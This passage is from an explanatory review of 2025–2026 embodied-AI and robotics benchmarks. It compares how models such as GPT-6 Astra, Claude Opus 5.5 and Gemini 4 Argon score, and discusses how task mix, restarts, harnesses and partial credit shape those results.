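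Chance could explain the difference in the totals. Astra solved eight tasks that Opus 5.5 did not, and Opus 5.5 solved five that Astra did not. Thirteen coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The difference in the kinds of tasks they solved is harder to attribute to chance. Astra's eight are all in manipulation or mobile manipulation, while three of Opus 5.5's five involve legged robots or drones. If the 13 tasks were split eight to five at random, Opus 5.5 would get all three of those about 3.5% of the time. But this grouping was chosen after the results were known, and one attempt per task is too few to tell whether either model would repeat its successes.

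The rules may also have favoured Astra. RobotWorld limits how many calls a model can spend on analysis without moving the robot, and Yang, Li and colleagues set the limits using records of Astra's attempts. Opus 5.5 tends to do more analysis before it acts. In the block-stacking task, it ran out of analysis calls after 313 steps, with only the first block placed, whereas Astra finished the stack in 635 steps.

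### The Embodied First Exam

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, assembled a much larger collection of 1,156 simulated tasks. It covers 47 robots of nine kinds: single arms, pairs of arms, mobile manipulators, dexterous hands, humanoids, four-legged robots, flying robots, a car and muscle-driven models of human limbs. The agents are coding agents, models that can write and run programs. They may control the robot step by step, write a program to control it or train a separate model to do so.

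The exam takes 745 of its tasks from 26 existing benchmarks, including VLABench and Behavior-1K from the February 2025 table. Of these tasks, 618 (83%) use one arm, two arms or a mobile manipulator. This supports the complaint that earlier benchmarks were narrow, although here they are narrower in the type of robot body than in the setting.

Wang and colleagues built 411 tasks in nine new groups to widen the range. Robots in these tasks untie knots, turn the pages of a book, write characters with a brush and play badminton or football against opponents. Some tasks give the goal only as a picture. Others mix harmless requests with dangerous ones that the agent should refuse.

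Wang and colleagues report scores on 456 of the harder tasks. They left out most of the tasks that they judged easy or that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved. In the main test condition, the agent gets only the robot's sensor readings and usually cannot restart, and the simulation pauses while the agent thinks. Each agent had one attempt at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 456 | Success rate |
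|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 110 | 24.1% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 46 | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 17 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 | 3.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 11 | 2.4% |

These percentages would be higher on the full set of tasks. The selection may also have put Astra at a slight disadvantage, because Luna is from the same model family and may do well on the same tasks.

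#### Which tasks the strongest agents solved

The three strongest agents solved 217 tasks between them, 64 more than Astra did alone. The tasks divide as follows:

| Solved by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All three | 43 |
| Astra and Argon | 30 |
| Astra and Opus 5.5 | 24 |
| Opus 5.5 and Argon | 20 |
| Astra only | 56 |
| Opus 5.5 only | 27 |
| Argon only | 17 |
| None of the three | 239 |

Astra solved only 59% of the tasks that Opus 5.5 solved. On one task, Opus 5.5 shut a jar's hinged lid and then moved the jar without breaking any safety rules, while Astra knocked the jar over. On another, Argon was the only agent to open a jam jar with a robot hand.

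Much of the disagreement between the three agents over which tasks they solved could be luck, because a second attempt by the same agent would also produce different successes. Opus 5.5 solved 16% of the tasks that Astra failed, and Argon solved 12%. Wang and colleagues also ran Astra again, this time without notifying it when it had succeeded, and it solved about 16% of 188 tasks it had failed earlier. The other models were therefore no more likely to solve a task that Astra had failed than Astra was on a second try. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of failures differ and the change to the software may have had its own effect.

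The results by type of task are somewhat better evidence of different strengths. Argon solved 39% of the tasks that involve transporting objects, more than Astra, although it was well behind Astra overall. Astra's lead was widest in tasks that require tools or precise contact.

#### What does carry over

Strong models mostly stay ahead of weak ones across domains. For each of the five weaker agents in the exam, at least 93% of the tasks it solved were also solved by an agent with a higher total. In RobotWorld, every task that Kimi, DeepSeek or Gemini 3.8 Flash completed was also completed by Astra or Opus 5.5. A test in one domain can therefore identify a generally weak model.

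The ranking of the strongest models is less stable across domains. On the 40 household tasks from ALFWorld and ALFRED described earlier, Argon completed 30 and Astra 29. Astra was almost ten points ahead in the exam, though the household results alone gave no reason to prefer it.

Rankings can also carry over from simulation to real robots. RoboLab is a simulated manipulation benchmark that supplies tasks to both RobotWorld and the exam. NVIDIA runs a RoboLab leaderboard and reports that the ranking of robot-control models there correlates strongly with their ranking in RoboArena, which tests them on real robots. This is good evidence that simulation can be used to compare models on manipulation. It doesn't show that a model with a 27% success rate in simulation would succeed as often on a real robot, or that the same ranking would hold for drones.

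### Changing the robot's body

*Embodied4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) tests models in control of a car, a drone and a robot arm. In the first of its two parts, a reference agent moves through each scene while the model answers questions about it, so every model sees the same images. This part has 1,149 questions and 13 sensor arrangements. In the second part, the model itself controls the vehicle or arm in 58 tasks, such as hovering over a swimming pool or closing a drawer, and gets one attempt at each.

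A model's score for each body, $S_b$, is the average of its question score and its control score. The overall score is the average for the three bodies:

$$S_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b=1}^{3} S_b, \qquad S_b = \frac{1}{2}\left(S^{b}_{\text{questions}} + S^{b}_{\text{control}}\right)$$

Separating perception from driving is useful because a model that describes a road correctly but drives off it has a different problem from one that misreads the road. Sohn and colleagues tested ten general models and four specialised ones, all from 2025 or earlier, and concluded that the main weakness was reasoning about space and time. The scoring may have exaggerated this weakness on questions that ask for a number, because an answer that is off by 1% or more gets no credit, such as an estimate of 10.1 metres for a distance of 10 metres.

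Embodied4C doesn't isolate the effect of the body, since the car, the drone and the arm also differ in their tasks, scenes and simulators. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in RobotWorld, where, for example, four-legged robots mainly have to keep their balance and arms mainly have to move objects.

The effects of the robot's body and the action level are also hard to separate. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), researchers at the robotics company Galbot tested Astra with grippers, dexterous hands, mobile robots and humanoids. On humanoids, Astra beat the baseline methods in 13 of 30 tasks, but it used ready-made controllers to coordinate the whole body. With dexterous hands, it succeeded in five of ten trials when it worked with a trained control model, but it struggled to coordinate the fingers when it controlled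 them directly. The humanoid results only show what Astra can do when another program handles balance.

Direct control is also slow. In the same study, a 30-second walking run took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulation was paused during the calls, but a real humanoid would have fallen over before the second one returned.

One way to separate the two effects is to give a model several methods of controlling the same robot, as Anthropic has done in its own robotics tests. The model could set the force of each motor, write a control program, train a controller or give simple directions to an existing one.

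### Laboratories and factories

Most of the tasks so far take place in homes, on tabletops or outdoors. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi et al., 2026) tests models on 164 laboratory tasks, using images from a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Some tasks are harmless, while in others the model should stop and call a person, or refuse.

The models answered multiple-choice questions and also wrote their own list of hazards and plan of action. Choosing the right option turned out to be a poor guide to the second part:

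| | Multiple choice (%) | Overall safety score, own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 |

On LABSHIELD, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the same multiple-choice score but differed by almost ten points on safety. Sun and colleagues describe the drop in scores from the multiple-choice part to the safety part as one between general and professional knowledge. However, they wrote both parts for the same laboratory scenes, so the drop may come more from the form of the question than from the setting. People did almost as well on the safety part as on the multiple-choice part, which suggests that the task was clear. The robot carried out none of the plans, so LABSHIELD tests whether a model recognises a hazard, not whether a robot can handle a flask safely.

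The Embodied First Exam includes two groups of nine simulated laboratory tasks. None of these 18 tasks is among the 456 used for the published scores, probably because they were too easy. That is mildly encouraging for simple laboratory tasks, but Astra's 33.6% score doesn't measure performance on them.

The best-designed factory benchmark comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, briefly reports in *中国信通院人工智能所发布具身智能基准测试工业场景专项评测结果* (2026) that the institute tested seven open models on seven industrial tasks with three robot bodies. It ran 147 tests, the number of possible combinations, and 3,234 rounds on real robots, or 22 per test. If every model did every task on every body, the results could show how much of a failure is due to the body and how much to the task, but Yicai gives no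 scores.

### Limits of broad benchmarks

Even a wide collection of tasks is not a representative sample of what robots might have to do, because researchers include the tasks for which someone has already built a simulator. All 11 of RobotWorld's driving tasks come from one project, and Yang, Li and colleagues warn that their results describe this collection, not robot use in general. RoboDojo, RoboLab, RoboCasa and Behavior-1K supply 45 of RobotWorld's 84 tasks and about a quarter of the exam's, so agreement between these two broad benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks.

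The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If $SR_d$ is a model's success rate in domain $d$ and $w_d$ is the weight of that domain, the overall score is

$$SR = \sum_d w_d \, SR_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

RobotWorld gives every task the same weight, so manipulation and mobile manipulation together make up 69% of the score. Other weights give a different winner:

| Weighting of RobotWorld | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
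|---|---|---|
| Every task equal | 19.0% | 15.5% |
| Five domains equal | 17.4% | 24.1% |
| Four domains equal, flight left out | 15.5% | 11.4% |

Opus 5.5 wins in the second row because of the four flight tasks, each worth five points of the overall score under that weighting. No choice of weights is neutral, not even the equal thirds in Embodied4C. A company that builds kitchen robots should look at the manipulation results and ignore the average. The exam has a similar problem, since four of its 35 groups contain just over half of the 456 tasks.

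A benchmark that covers many domains can also test each one less thoroughly. One GOAT-Bench test set alone has 2,669 object searches, enough to compare types of goal. Many groups in the exam have only a handful of scored tasks, and in a group of five, one lucky success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Broad collections are also harder to check. The exam has no reference solution for 392 of its 1,156 tasks, so some of those 392 may be impossible under the test conditions. Lai and colleagues similarly note that software that generates benchmark tasks saves work on writing them but adds work on checking them.

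Repeating each task several times would help most, but it is expensive. At list prices, Astra's attempts in the exam's main condition cost $27 each on average, or about $12,000 for all 456 tasks. Five attempts at each task would cost over $60,000 for a single agent.

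## What an overall success rate cannot show

Running every task five times would make a success rate more precise, but it would not explain the failures. A robot that leaves a warm apple slice on the table may have mistaken a cupboard for the fridge, left the cooling out of its plan or fumbled the fridge door. Critics of coarse scores object that one overall number hides such differences. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

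1. An agent completes a task only if its perception, its planning and its execution all succeed.
2. The success rate records only the joint result.
3. Agents with different weaknesses can therefore have the same success rate.

One example comes from a public table of Yang and colleagues' EmbodiedBench results, which covers 969 tasks and 11 models and includes extracts from the models' replies. In this task, a robot arm has to stack a maroon cylinder and a navy one. There are four cylinders, and the model has to tell their colours from the image.

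Of the six models with replies in the table, only Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded, so it presumably had the colours right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen-VL-Max and Llama 3.2 90B found the maroon and navy cylinders in the same places as Qwen2.5-VL-72B but still failed, probably because of their movements. Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL2.5-78B each got at least one of the two colours wrong and so chose a wrong cylinder. The five failed models all scored zero, although better vision would have helped only two of them.

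### The same score from different weaknesses

If the three stages succeed or fail independently, the success rate is the product of their reliabilities:

$$SR = p_{\text{perception}} \times p_{\text{planning}} \times p_{\text{execution}}$$

Suppose one agent sees badly and another plans badly, and both get a new vision system that works 90% of the time:

| | Perception | Planning | Execution | Success rate | With the new vision system |
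|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that sees badly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40.5% | 72.9% |
| Agent that plans badly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 40.5% | 40.5% |

The new system raises the score of the agent that sees badly by 32 points but does not change the score of the agent that plans badly. No one could have predicted this difference from the overall success rate, because a product of 40.5% implies only that each stage works at least 40.5% of the time.

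An agent can also get a low score without any weak stage, because small chances of error add up over a long task. If a task takes 15 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 86%. An agent that gets each action right 96% of the time would complete the 22-action plan for the cold apple slice in about 41% of its attempts. Its score would be almost the same as those of the two agents in the table, but it needs shorter plans or a way to recover from errors.

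### If the stages are not independent

Real stages affect each other. A cluttered kitchen makes an apple harder to see and also harder to grasp. The product still holds, but each factor now depends on what came before:

$$SR = P(\text{see}) \times P(\text{plan} \mid \text{see}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{see, plan})$$

Here $P(\text{plan} \mid \text{see})$ is the reliability of the agent's planning in the episodes where it saw correctly.

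Researchers can't calculate an agent's overall success rate by measuring its stages separately and multiplying the results. An agent whose stages work 50%, 90% and 90% of the time may succeed in as many as 50% of its episodes if the failures overlap as much as possible, or as few as 30% if they never coincide. For 15 steps at 95% each, the range is 25% to 95%.

The benefit of fixing one ability also becomes uncertain. Suppose an agent sees correctly in half of its episodes, and researchers know how well it plans and acts only in that half. Perfect vision could then leave its success rate at 40.5% or raise it as high as 90.5%, depending on how the agent would have done in the other half. Those episodes may take place in the hardest kitchens, where it would also have planned badly.

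An agent that can recover from mistakes succeeds more often. If it has a 95% chance of completing each step, notices every failure and can retry once with the same chance, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the 15-step task succeeds about 96% of the time. A planner that detects its mistakes and retries can therefore outperform one that makes fewer mistakes but cannot correct them.

Even the first premise has exceptions. GPT-4o did as well on EmbodiedBench's household tasks without images as with them, so an agent can sometimes do without visual perception. But these complications don't change the conclusion, because they only add more ways to reach the same score.

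Wang and colleagues came close to testing such a repair in the Embodied First Exam. They used other AI agents to label the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. They then gave GPT-6 Astra the exact state of every object, which removes much of the perception problem, and compared the results with those of a plain second attempt. The agent received no signal of success in either run.

| Stage at which Astra had failed | Failures | Solved with exact state | Solved in a plain second attempt |
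|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (such as getting an object into a container) | 97 | 34% | 14% |
| Precise (such as a tight fit) | 91 | 21% | 19% |

The exact state helped a good deal when Astra had failed at a coarse stage, but hardly at all when it had failed at a precise stage. Both kinds of failure count the same in its overall score.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Two models in EmbodiedBench's tables have the same score but different strengths. The figures below, all percentages, are from the July 2025 version, which kept the February 2025 scores for both models. EmbodiedBench reports the four environments separately, and the last column is the plain average of the four.

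| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 | 50.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.7 | 58.7 | 45.0 | 28.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 21.1 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.3 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 16.7 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o completed 585 of the 1,128 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 588. Claude completed 50 more in the two household environments, while GPT-4o completed 39 more in navigation and eight more in manipulation. The manipulation gap could be due to chance, but the other two probably are not. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro also have similar averages, although Flash completed twice as many navigation tasks.

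The navigation score also combines tasks on which the models rank differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40 of the 60 basic navigation tasks and GPT-4o solved 33. On the 60 tasks in which the target is out of view at the start, GPT-4o led by 33 to 16. Claude's difficulty was therefore limited to some kinds of navigation, and searching for a hidden target seems to have been a large part of it.

(The text of the published paper credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet with leads of 14.6 and 5.6 points over GPT-4o in two groups of manipulation tasks. In the paper's own table, those leads belong to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties with GPT-4o in both groups.)

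All five models are long out of date, but the same thing happened in late 2026. In the Embodied First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had almost the same success rate (25.0% and 24.1%). Wang and colleagues also ran 391 of the scored tasks in an easier condition, in which the agent can read the full state of the simulator and restart without limit. Opus 5.5 solved 59.3% of these and Argon only 42.7%. Opus 5.5 evidently lost more than Argon when it had neither full information nor restarts, while Argon failed many more tasks even when it had both.

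### Whether one general ability explains the differences

Agents may differ mainly in a single general ability, in which case an overall score would capture nearly everything worth knowing about them.

Yang and colleagues' tables give this objection some support. Across their 24 models, the scores for any two environments have a correlation of 0.60 to 0.92. Principal component analysis finds the combination of scores that captures the most variation, and here that one combination accounts for about 80% of it. A model that is good in one environment is usually good in the others. Most of the remaining variation, about 14% of the total, separates models that do relatively better in the two household-type environments from those that do relatively better in navigation.

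However, the 24 models range from small open-weight ones that complete almost nothing to the best available at the time, and this wide range makes any general factor look strong. Six of them average 40% or more: the five in the table above and InternVL3-78B. Among these six, the correlation between EB-ALFRED and EB-Navigation is about −0.5. Six is a small sample, and selecting models by their average produces some of the negative correlation, because a model that is weak in one area must be strong in another to qualify. But anyone choosing among leading models makes the same selection.

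The largest study of the question covers robot arms. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, analysed 395,092 trials by 44 agents on four simulated manipulation benchmarks. Most of the agents were models trained on robot data, and three were general language models. The analysis uses item response theory, which exam boards use to place students and questions on one scale. If $P$ is the expected score of agent $m$ on task $t$, then

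$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\mu_m + \gamma_{ms} - \beta_t}{c}$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the agent's general capability, $\beta_t$ is the difficulty of the task and $\gamma_{ms}$ is an offset for the agent's performance in benchmark setting $s$. The constant $c$ puts ratings on the chess scale, so an agent rated 400 points above a task has an expected score of 91%.

To test the scale, the team hid all of an agent's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. The predicted average score was off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 points for a guess based on how other agents did on the same tasks. A single number per agent is therefore quite useful for predicting its results on another manipulation benchmark.

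The scale predicted that OpenVLA-OFT, a model trained on robot data, would score 58.3% on the LIBERO benchmark, but it scored 97.2% because its developers had tuned that version for LIBERO. Results on LIBERO, which uses one arm, also predicted results on RoboTwin 2.0, which uses two, less accurately than the simple guess did. The three general language models differed from the rest, scoring 12 points higher than predicted on open-ended tasks, 7 points lower on tasks that need precision and 9 points lower on long ones. This pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from three agents on one benchmark.

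The scale separates weak agents from strong ones much better than it separates strong agents from each other. General capability runs from 1,188 to 2,078 points across all 44 agents, but the top eight lie within 169 points. A typical benchmark-specific offset in the model is about 174 points, so among the top eight it can matter as much as the entire difference in general capability.

Studies of language models on text tasks give mixed evidence on whether different tasks measure the same ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and found that benchmarks are more closely related than the usual way of reporting them implies. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested whether a single ability explains models' performance on planning problems and found evidence for two. No published study seems to have applied either method to EmbodiedBench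 task by task. The public table would allow it, but 11 models are too few to separate several abilities reliably.

Agents also tend to fail at the same stages of a task, which supports the objection. In the Embodied First Exam, when two of the three strongest agents failed the same task, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time on average, compared with 31% expected by chance. Some of what looks like one agent's weakness is therefore a step that is hard for agents in general.

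The evidence supports one general ability as a good first approximation, particularly for spotting weak agents. It doesn't support using the overall score to choose between two strong agents, and the score doesn't show a developer what to fix.

### Users who only want the task done

Someone who buys a household robot may not care whether it fails because of bad vision or bad planning. The overall success rate would be the right measure for this buyer if the benchmark's tasks matched the tasks the buyer wants done.

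Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, part of a textbook on AI evaluation, points out that people almost never care about the particular items in a test and report the score because they expect it to generalise. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) object that people routinely treat a robotics score as evidence of general ability when it measures success in one fixed set-up.

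The EmbodiedBench pair shows why this matters to a buyer. GPT-4o succeeded 57.7% of the time both in the two household-type environments combined and in navigation, so any mix of the two gives the same result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 66.0% of the time in the household-type environments and 44.7% in navigation. If household chores made up 80% of the buyer's tasks and navigation the rest, Claude would succeed about 62% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would succeed about 49% of the time. Claude is the better choice only if chores make up more than about 61% of the work, and the buyer can't work this out from two identical averages.

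Buyers also care how a robot fails. One exam task is to put three batteries into a bin. Opus 5.5, Argon and Astra each delivered the first battery and then tipped the robot over on the way to the second. The success rate counts a fall the same as an attempt that leaves the robot standing safely and the batteries unmoved.

### Whether partial credit is enough

Partial credit recovers some of the information that a success rate leaves out, and it is most useful when a task is so hard that every agent fails. All eight agents in the exam had a success rate of zero at packing a lunch box in the main condition, but the three strongest packed three or four foods each, Kimi 3.1 Pro packed two and the other four packed none.

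Many failures earn no partial credit. On tasks with at least two stages, Wang and colleagues recorded no progress in 27% to 36% of the failed attempts by the three strongest agents, and in 44% to 64% of those by the weaker ones. Partial credit also has little effect on rankings. When Yang, Goh and colleagues recalculated their scale from full successes alone, the agents' ratings moved by a median of 18 points and their order stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.996).

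Partial credit measures how far an agent got, not why it stopped. In one of the exam's tasks, a robot has to catch a ball in a cup twice. Seven of the eight agents caught it once and missed the second catch, each in a different way, but partial credit would give all seven the same half mark.

An agent that puts an apple slice on the table without cooling it gets half credit, whether it left the fridge out of its plan or planned to cool the slice but stopped too soon because it believed it had finished. In the sample of GPT-4o's household failures that Yang and colleagues sorted by hand, missing steps made up 23% of the errors and wrong decisions to stop 13%. An agent that leaves out steps needs to plan better, while one that stops too soon needs to check its own work.

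## How test conditions and success checks change the score

An agent's score depends partly on what the benchmark gives it, and Yang and colleagues measured the effect of several of these aids. GPT-4o left steps out of its household plans even with ten worked examples in the prompt. With no examples, success on EmbodiedBench's basic household tasks fell to around 40%, compared with GPT-4o's usual 64%.

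Withholding the text feedback lowered GPT-4o's score by ten points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by eight on the same tasks. On the basic manipulation tasks, Yang and colleagues removed the numbered boxes around the objects. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 39.6% to 27.1%, and Claude's from 37.5% to 29.2%. The manipulation set has only 48 tasks, so Claude's drop amounts to four tasks.

Other test settings raised the score. Claude completed eight more of the 48 manipulation tasks when its two worked examples included pictures as well as text. Images of 500 by 500 pixels worked better than smaller or larger ones. Both models date from 2024, but the strongest agents of late 2026 are at least as sensitive to test conditions.

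### Three settings for the same task

Wang and colleagues designed the Embodied First Exam to measure how much test conditions affect scores. They grade a task in up to three settings with the same starting scene, success rule and time limit.

In the Privileged setting, the easier condition, the agent has full information, unlimited restarts and its own copy of the simulator to experiment in. It submits a recording of the robot's commands or, for some tasks, a control program. A separate program then replays the commands in a fresh copy of the scene and applies the success check. Moving an object directly in the agent's own copy does not help, because the replay includes only the robot's commands.

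The exam's main scores come from the Standard setting. In this setting, the simulator runs where the agent cannot access it and pauses while the agent thinks. The agent receives camera images with depth and readings from the robot's joints, and it sends commands in short batches. Nine of the exam's 35 task groups allow between 3 and 50 restarts, and the others allow none.

The Realtime setting is the same except that the world keeps moving while the agent thinks. This takes a lot of computing power, so Wang and colleagues have used it only for tasks with moving objects or opponents, such as catching a ball.

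The setting has a large effect on the score. Of the 391 scored tasks with both a Privileged and a Standard version, GPT-6 Astra solved 303 (77%) in the Privileged setting and 116 (30%) in the Standard setting. On the 54 tasks with a Realtime version, Astra solved 23 in the Standard setting and 17 in Realtime. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 solved tasks to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15 to 5.

One task is to carry three sheets of plywood from a garden into a corridor. In the Privileged setting, Opus 5.5 wrote separate scripts for grasping, opening the door and carrying, and tested each in its copy of the simulator, where it could restart after a fall. Its answer passed. In the Standard setting, it picked up two sheets, then drove the robot backwards and sideways without checking the cameras until the robot hit a kerb and tipped over.

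The setting also changes how agents work. In a sample of 1,489 attempts, agents wrote a program to produce the robot's motion in 82% of the Privileged attempts and 97% of the Realtime ones. In 61% of the Standard attempts, they sent one batch of commands at a time and looked at the result before choosing the next. The Privileged score therefore largely measures how well an agent can program with a simulator available.

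Computing resources also affect the score. In one task, the agent controls two humanoid robots in a simulated football match against a trained opponent. One version provides a graphics processor, training software and practice copies of the match, while the other provides only ordinary processors. Across the Standard and Realtime settings, agents won 4 of 20 matches with the extra resources and none of 20 without them. Astra won 10–8 with them and lost 3–13 without them.

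### Exact positions and unlimited restarts

To find out why the Standard setting is so much harder, Wang and colleagues gave Astra two features of the Privileged setting while it worked in the Standard one. One was a command that returns the exact position, size and speed of every object. The other was unlimited restarts and the ability to save a moment and return to it. The table shows success rates in per cent. Its baseline is 28% instead of 30% because 50 of the 391 tasks ran in Realtime in this experiment.

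| What Astra had | All 391 tasks | The 50 Realtime tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 28 | 30 |
| Exact object positions | 45 | 38 |
| Unlimited restarts and saved moments | 53 | 64 |
| Both | 68 | 80 |
| Privileged setting | 77 | 84 |
| Neither feature, and no notice of success | 31 | 26 |

Giving the agent exact positions raised the score by 17 points, allowing restarts raised it by 25, and doing both raised it by 40, so the gains were nearly additive. Restarts more than doubled the success rate on the Realtime tasks. An agent has no time to reason about a ball in mid-air, for example, but restarts let it retry the catch until it succeeds.

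With unlimited restarts, Astra solved 206 tasks, but only 14% of these successes came in the first episode, and 66% came in episodes that began from a saved point in the task. Astra would save the scene before a hard step and repeat that step without redoing the earlier ones. A real robot cannot do this, so the 53% score is a poor guide to how often Astra would finish a task on a real robot in one attempt.

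Restarts also helped with precise steps, such as tight fits, where exact positions had made almost no difference. With unlimited restarts, Astra solved 36% of the tasks it had failed at such a step, about twice as many as in a plain second attempt.

Even with both features, Astra scored nine points below its Privileged score. Wang and colleagues suggest that other Privileged abilities may explain part of this gap, such as advancing the simulation one small step at a time and calling ready-made planning functions. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of chance variation. The overall score rose by three points when the notice of success was hidden, which should not help, so differences of that size between two runs mean little.

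### The same model in a different harness

Wang and colleagues also changed the harness. They ran the three strongest models on the 456 scored tasks in the Standard setting, using the coding harnesses of OpenAI (Codex), Anthropic (Claude Code) and Google (Antigravity CLI). The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 22 | – |
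| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 25 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 25 | 24 |

Astra has a clear lead when each model runs in its own company's harness, but it comes last, by only three points, when all three run in Claude Code.

An adapter translated requests between one company's harness and another's model, so the mixed runs only approximate a normal set-up. The adapter may account for some of the 12 points Astra lost. But Opus 5.5 and Argon did no worse in another company's harness, so the adapter does not always lower scores.

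Argon's results show that a harness can lower a score for reasons unrelated to robotics. When Google's content filter blocks one of the model's replies, Antigravity CLI ends the session, whereas Codex resends the request. In Antigravity CLI, only 5% of attempts with a blocked reply succeeded.

The Privileged setting had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues examined 221 of Argon's failures there. In 163 of them, the filter had stopped the session, the agent had never submitted an answer, or both. Opus 5.5 led Argon by almost 17 points in that setting, and much of that lead may come from such lost attempts.

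### Demonstrations and ten times the steps

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* uses more generous conditions, testing Astra in twelve simulated benchmark settings with two kinds of help.

The first was access to demonstrations. Most robot models learn from recordings of successful attempts, so the team let Astra study the same recordings where they existed. Before the test, Astra made a package of notes, reference movements, pictures and helper programs for each task. The team then froze the package, and every test episode began with a new session of the unchanged model, which could read the package.

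The second was time to correct mistakes. Benchmarks limit the number of steps in an episode, and the team noticed that this limit often stopped Astra while it was recovering from an error, so they let unsuccessful episodes continue to ten times the normal limit. The table shows success rates in per cent for the same episodes at both limits.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Normal step limit | Ten times the limit |
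|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | One arm, with scenes altered to expose memorised movements | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| LIBERO-Long++ | One arm, several steps on a cluttered table | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | One arm, long chains of steps | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| RoboLab | One arm, no demonstrations available | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| RoboDojo | Two arms, including precise tasks | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| Bench2Dex | Two hands with fingers | 25.6 | 61.5 |
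| LHPR-VLN | Navigation with many stages | 25.4 | 28.9 |

Scores on the three LIBERO benchmarks are close to the maximum, so these benchmarks can hardly distinguish between future models under these conditions. Scores on RoboDojo and Bench2Dex rose most with the extra steps. On RoboDojo, Astra finished about three quarters of the episodes it had not completed within the normal limit.

Extra steps helped little when a mistake was permanent. In one RoboDojo task, the cup tipped over and spilled its liquid. Astra stood the cup up again and went on pouring, but could not undo the spill. Extra steps also helped little on long navigation tasks, because Astra lost track of its plan and wandered.

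The demonstrations helped most when they closely matched the test. On four humanoid tasks, they raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% within the normal limit. In RoboDojo, Astra did worst on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own. In a study the team cites, a single demonstration lowered Astra's success rate on RoboDojo, so the effect seems to depend on how many demonstrations the agent gets and how it uses them.

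#### Cost and time

Even the easy tasks were slow. A LIBERO-Long++ episode took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens (the units of text a model processes), which cost roughly a dollar by the team's rule of thumb. A LIBERO-Ultra-Long episode took nearly two hours and used about nine million tokens. With the extended limit, RoboDojo episodes averaged more than three hours.

The step limit applies to the robot's movements but not to the time the model spends computing. RoboDojo's normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while Astra averaged 55 minutes of computing per episode. On average, the simulation was paused for at least 40 times as long as the robot could move.

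#### One model, many scores

The team also varied Astra's harness on RoboDojo while keeping the normal step limit:

| Set-up | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Astra sets the angle of each joint | 9.7% | 1.1 million |
| Astra chooses positions for the gripper, one at a time | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| The same, with demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| Demonstrations, plus a trained robot model whose movements Astra checks | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

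The trained robot model scored 6.9% by itself, so the combined system in the last row did far better than either part alone. Including results with the extended step limit, Astra's scores on this benchmark range from about 10% to 82%. No single score in that range represents Astra's true ability at RoboDojo, and comparing Astra with another model means little unless both had the same help.

### Real robots

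In the same team's trials on real robots, neither demonstrations nor extra steps were freely available. A time limit, normally 60 minutes, replaced the step limit, and a person judged whether each attempt succeeded.

Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials with rigid objects, in line with its LIBERO scores, but failed all 11 plug insertions. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one robot and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search tasks on another.

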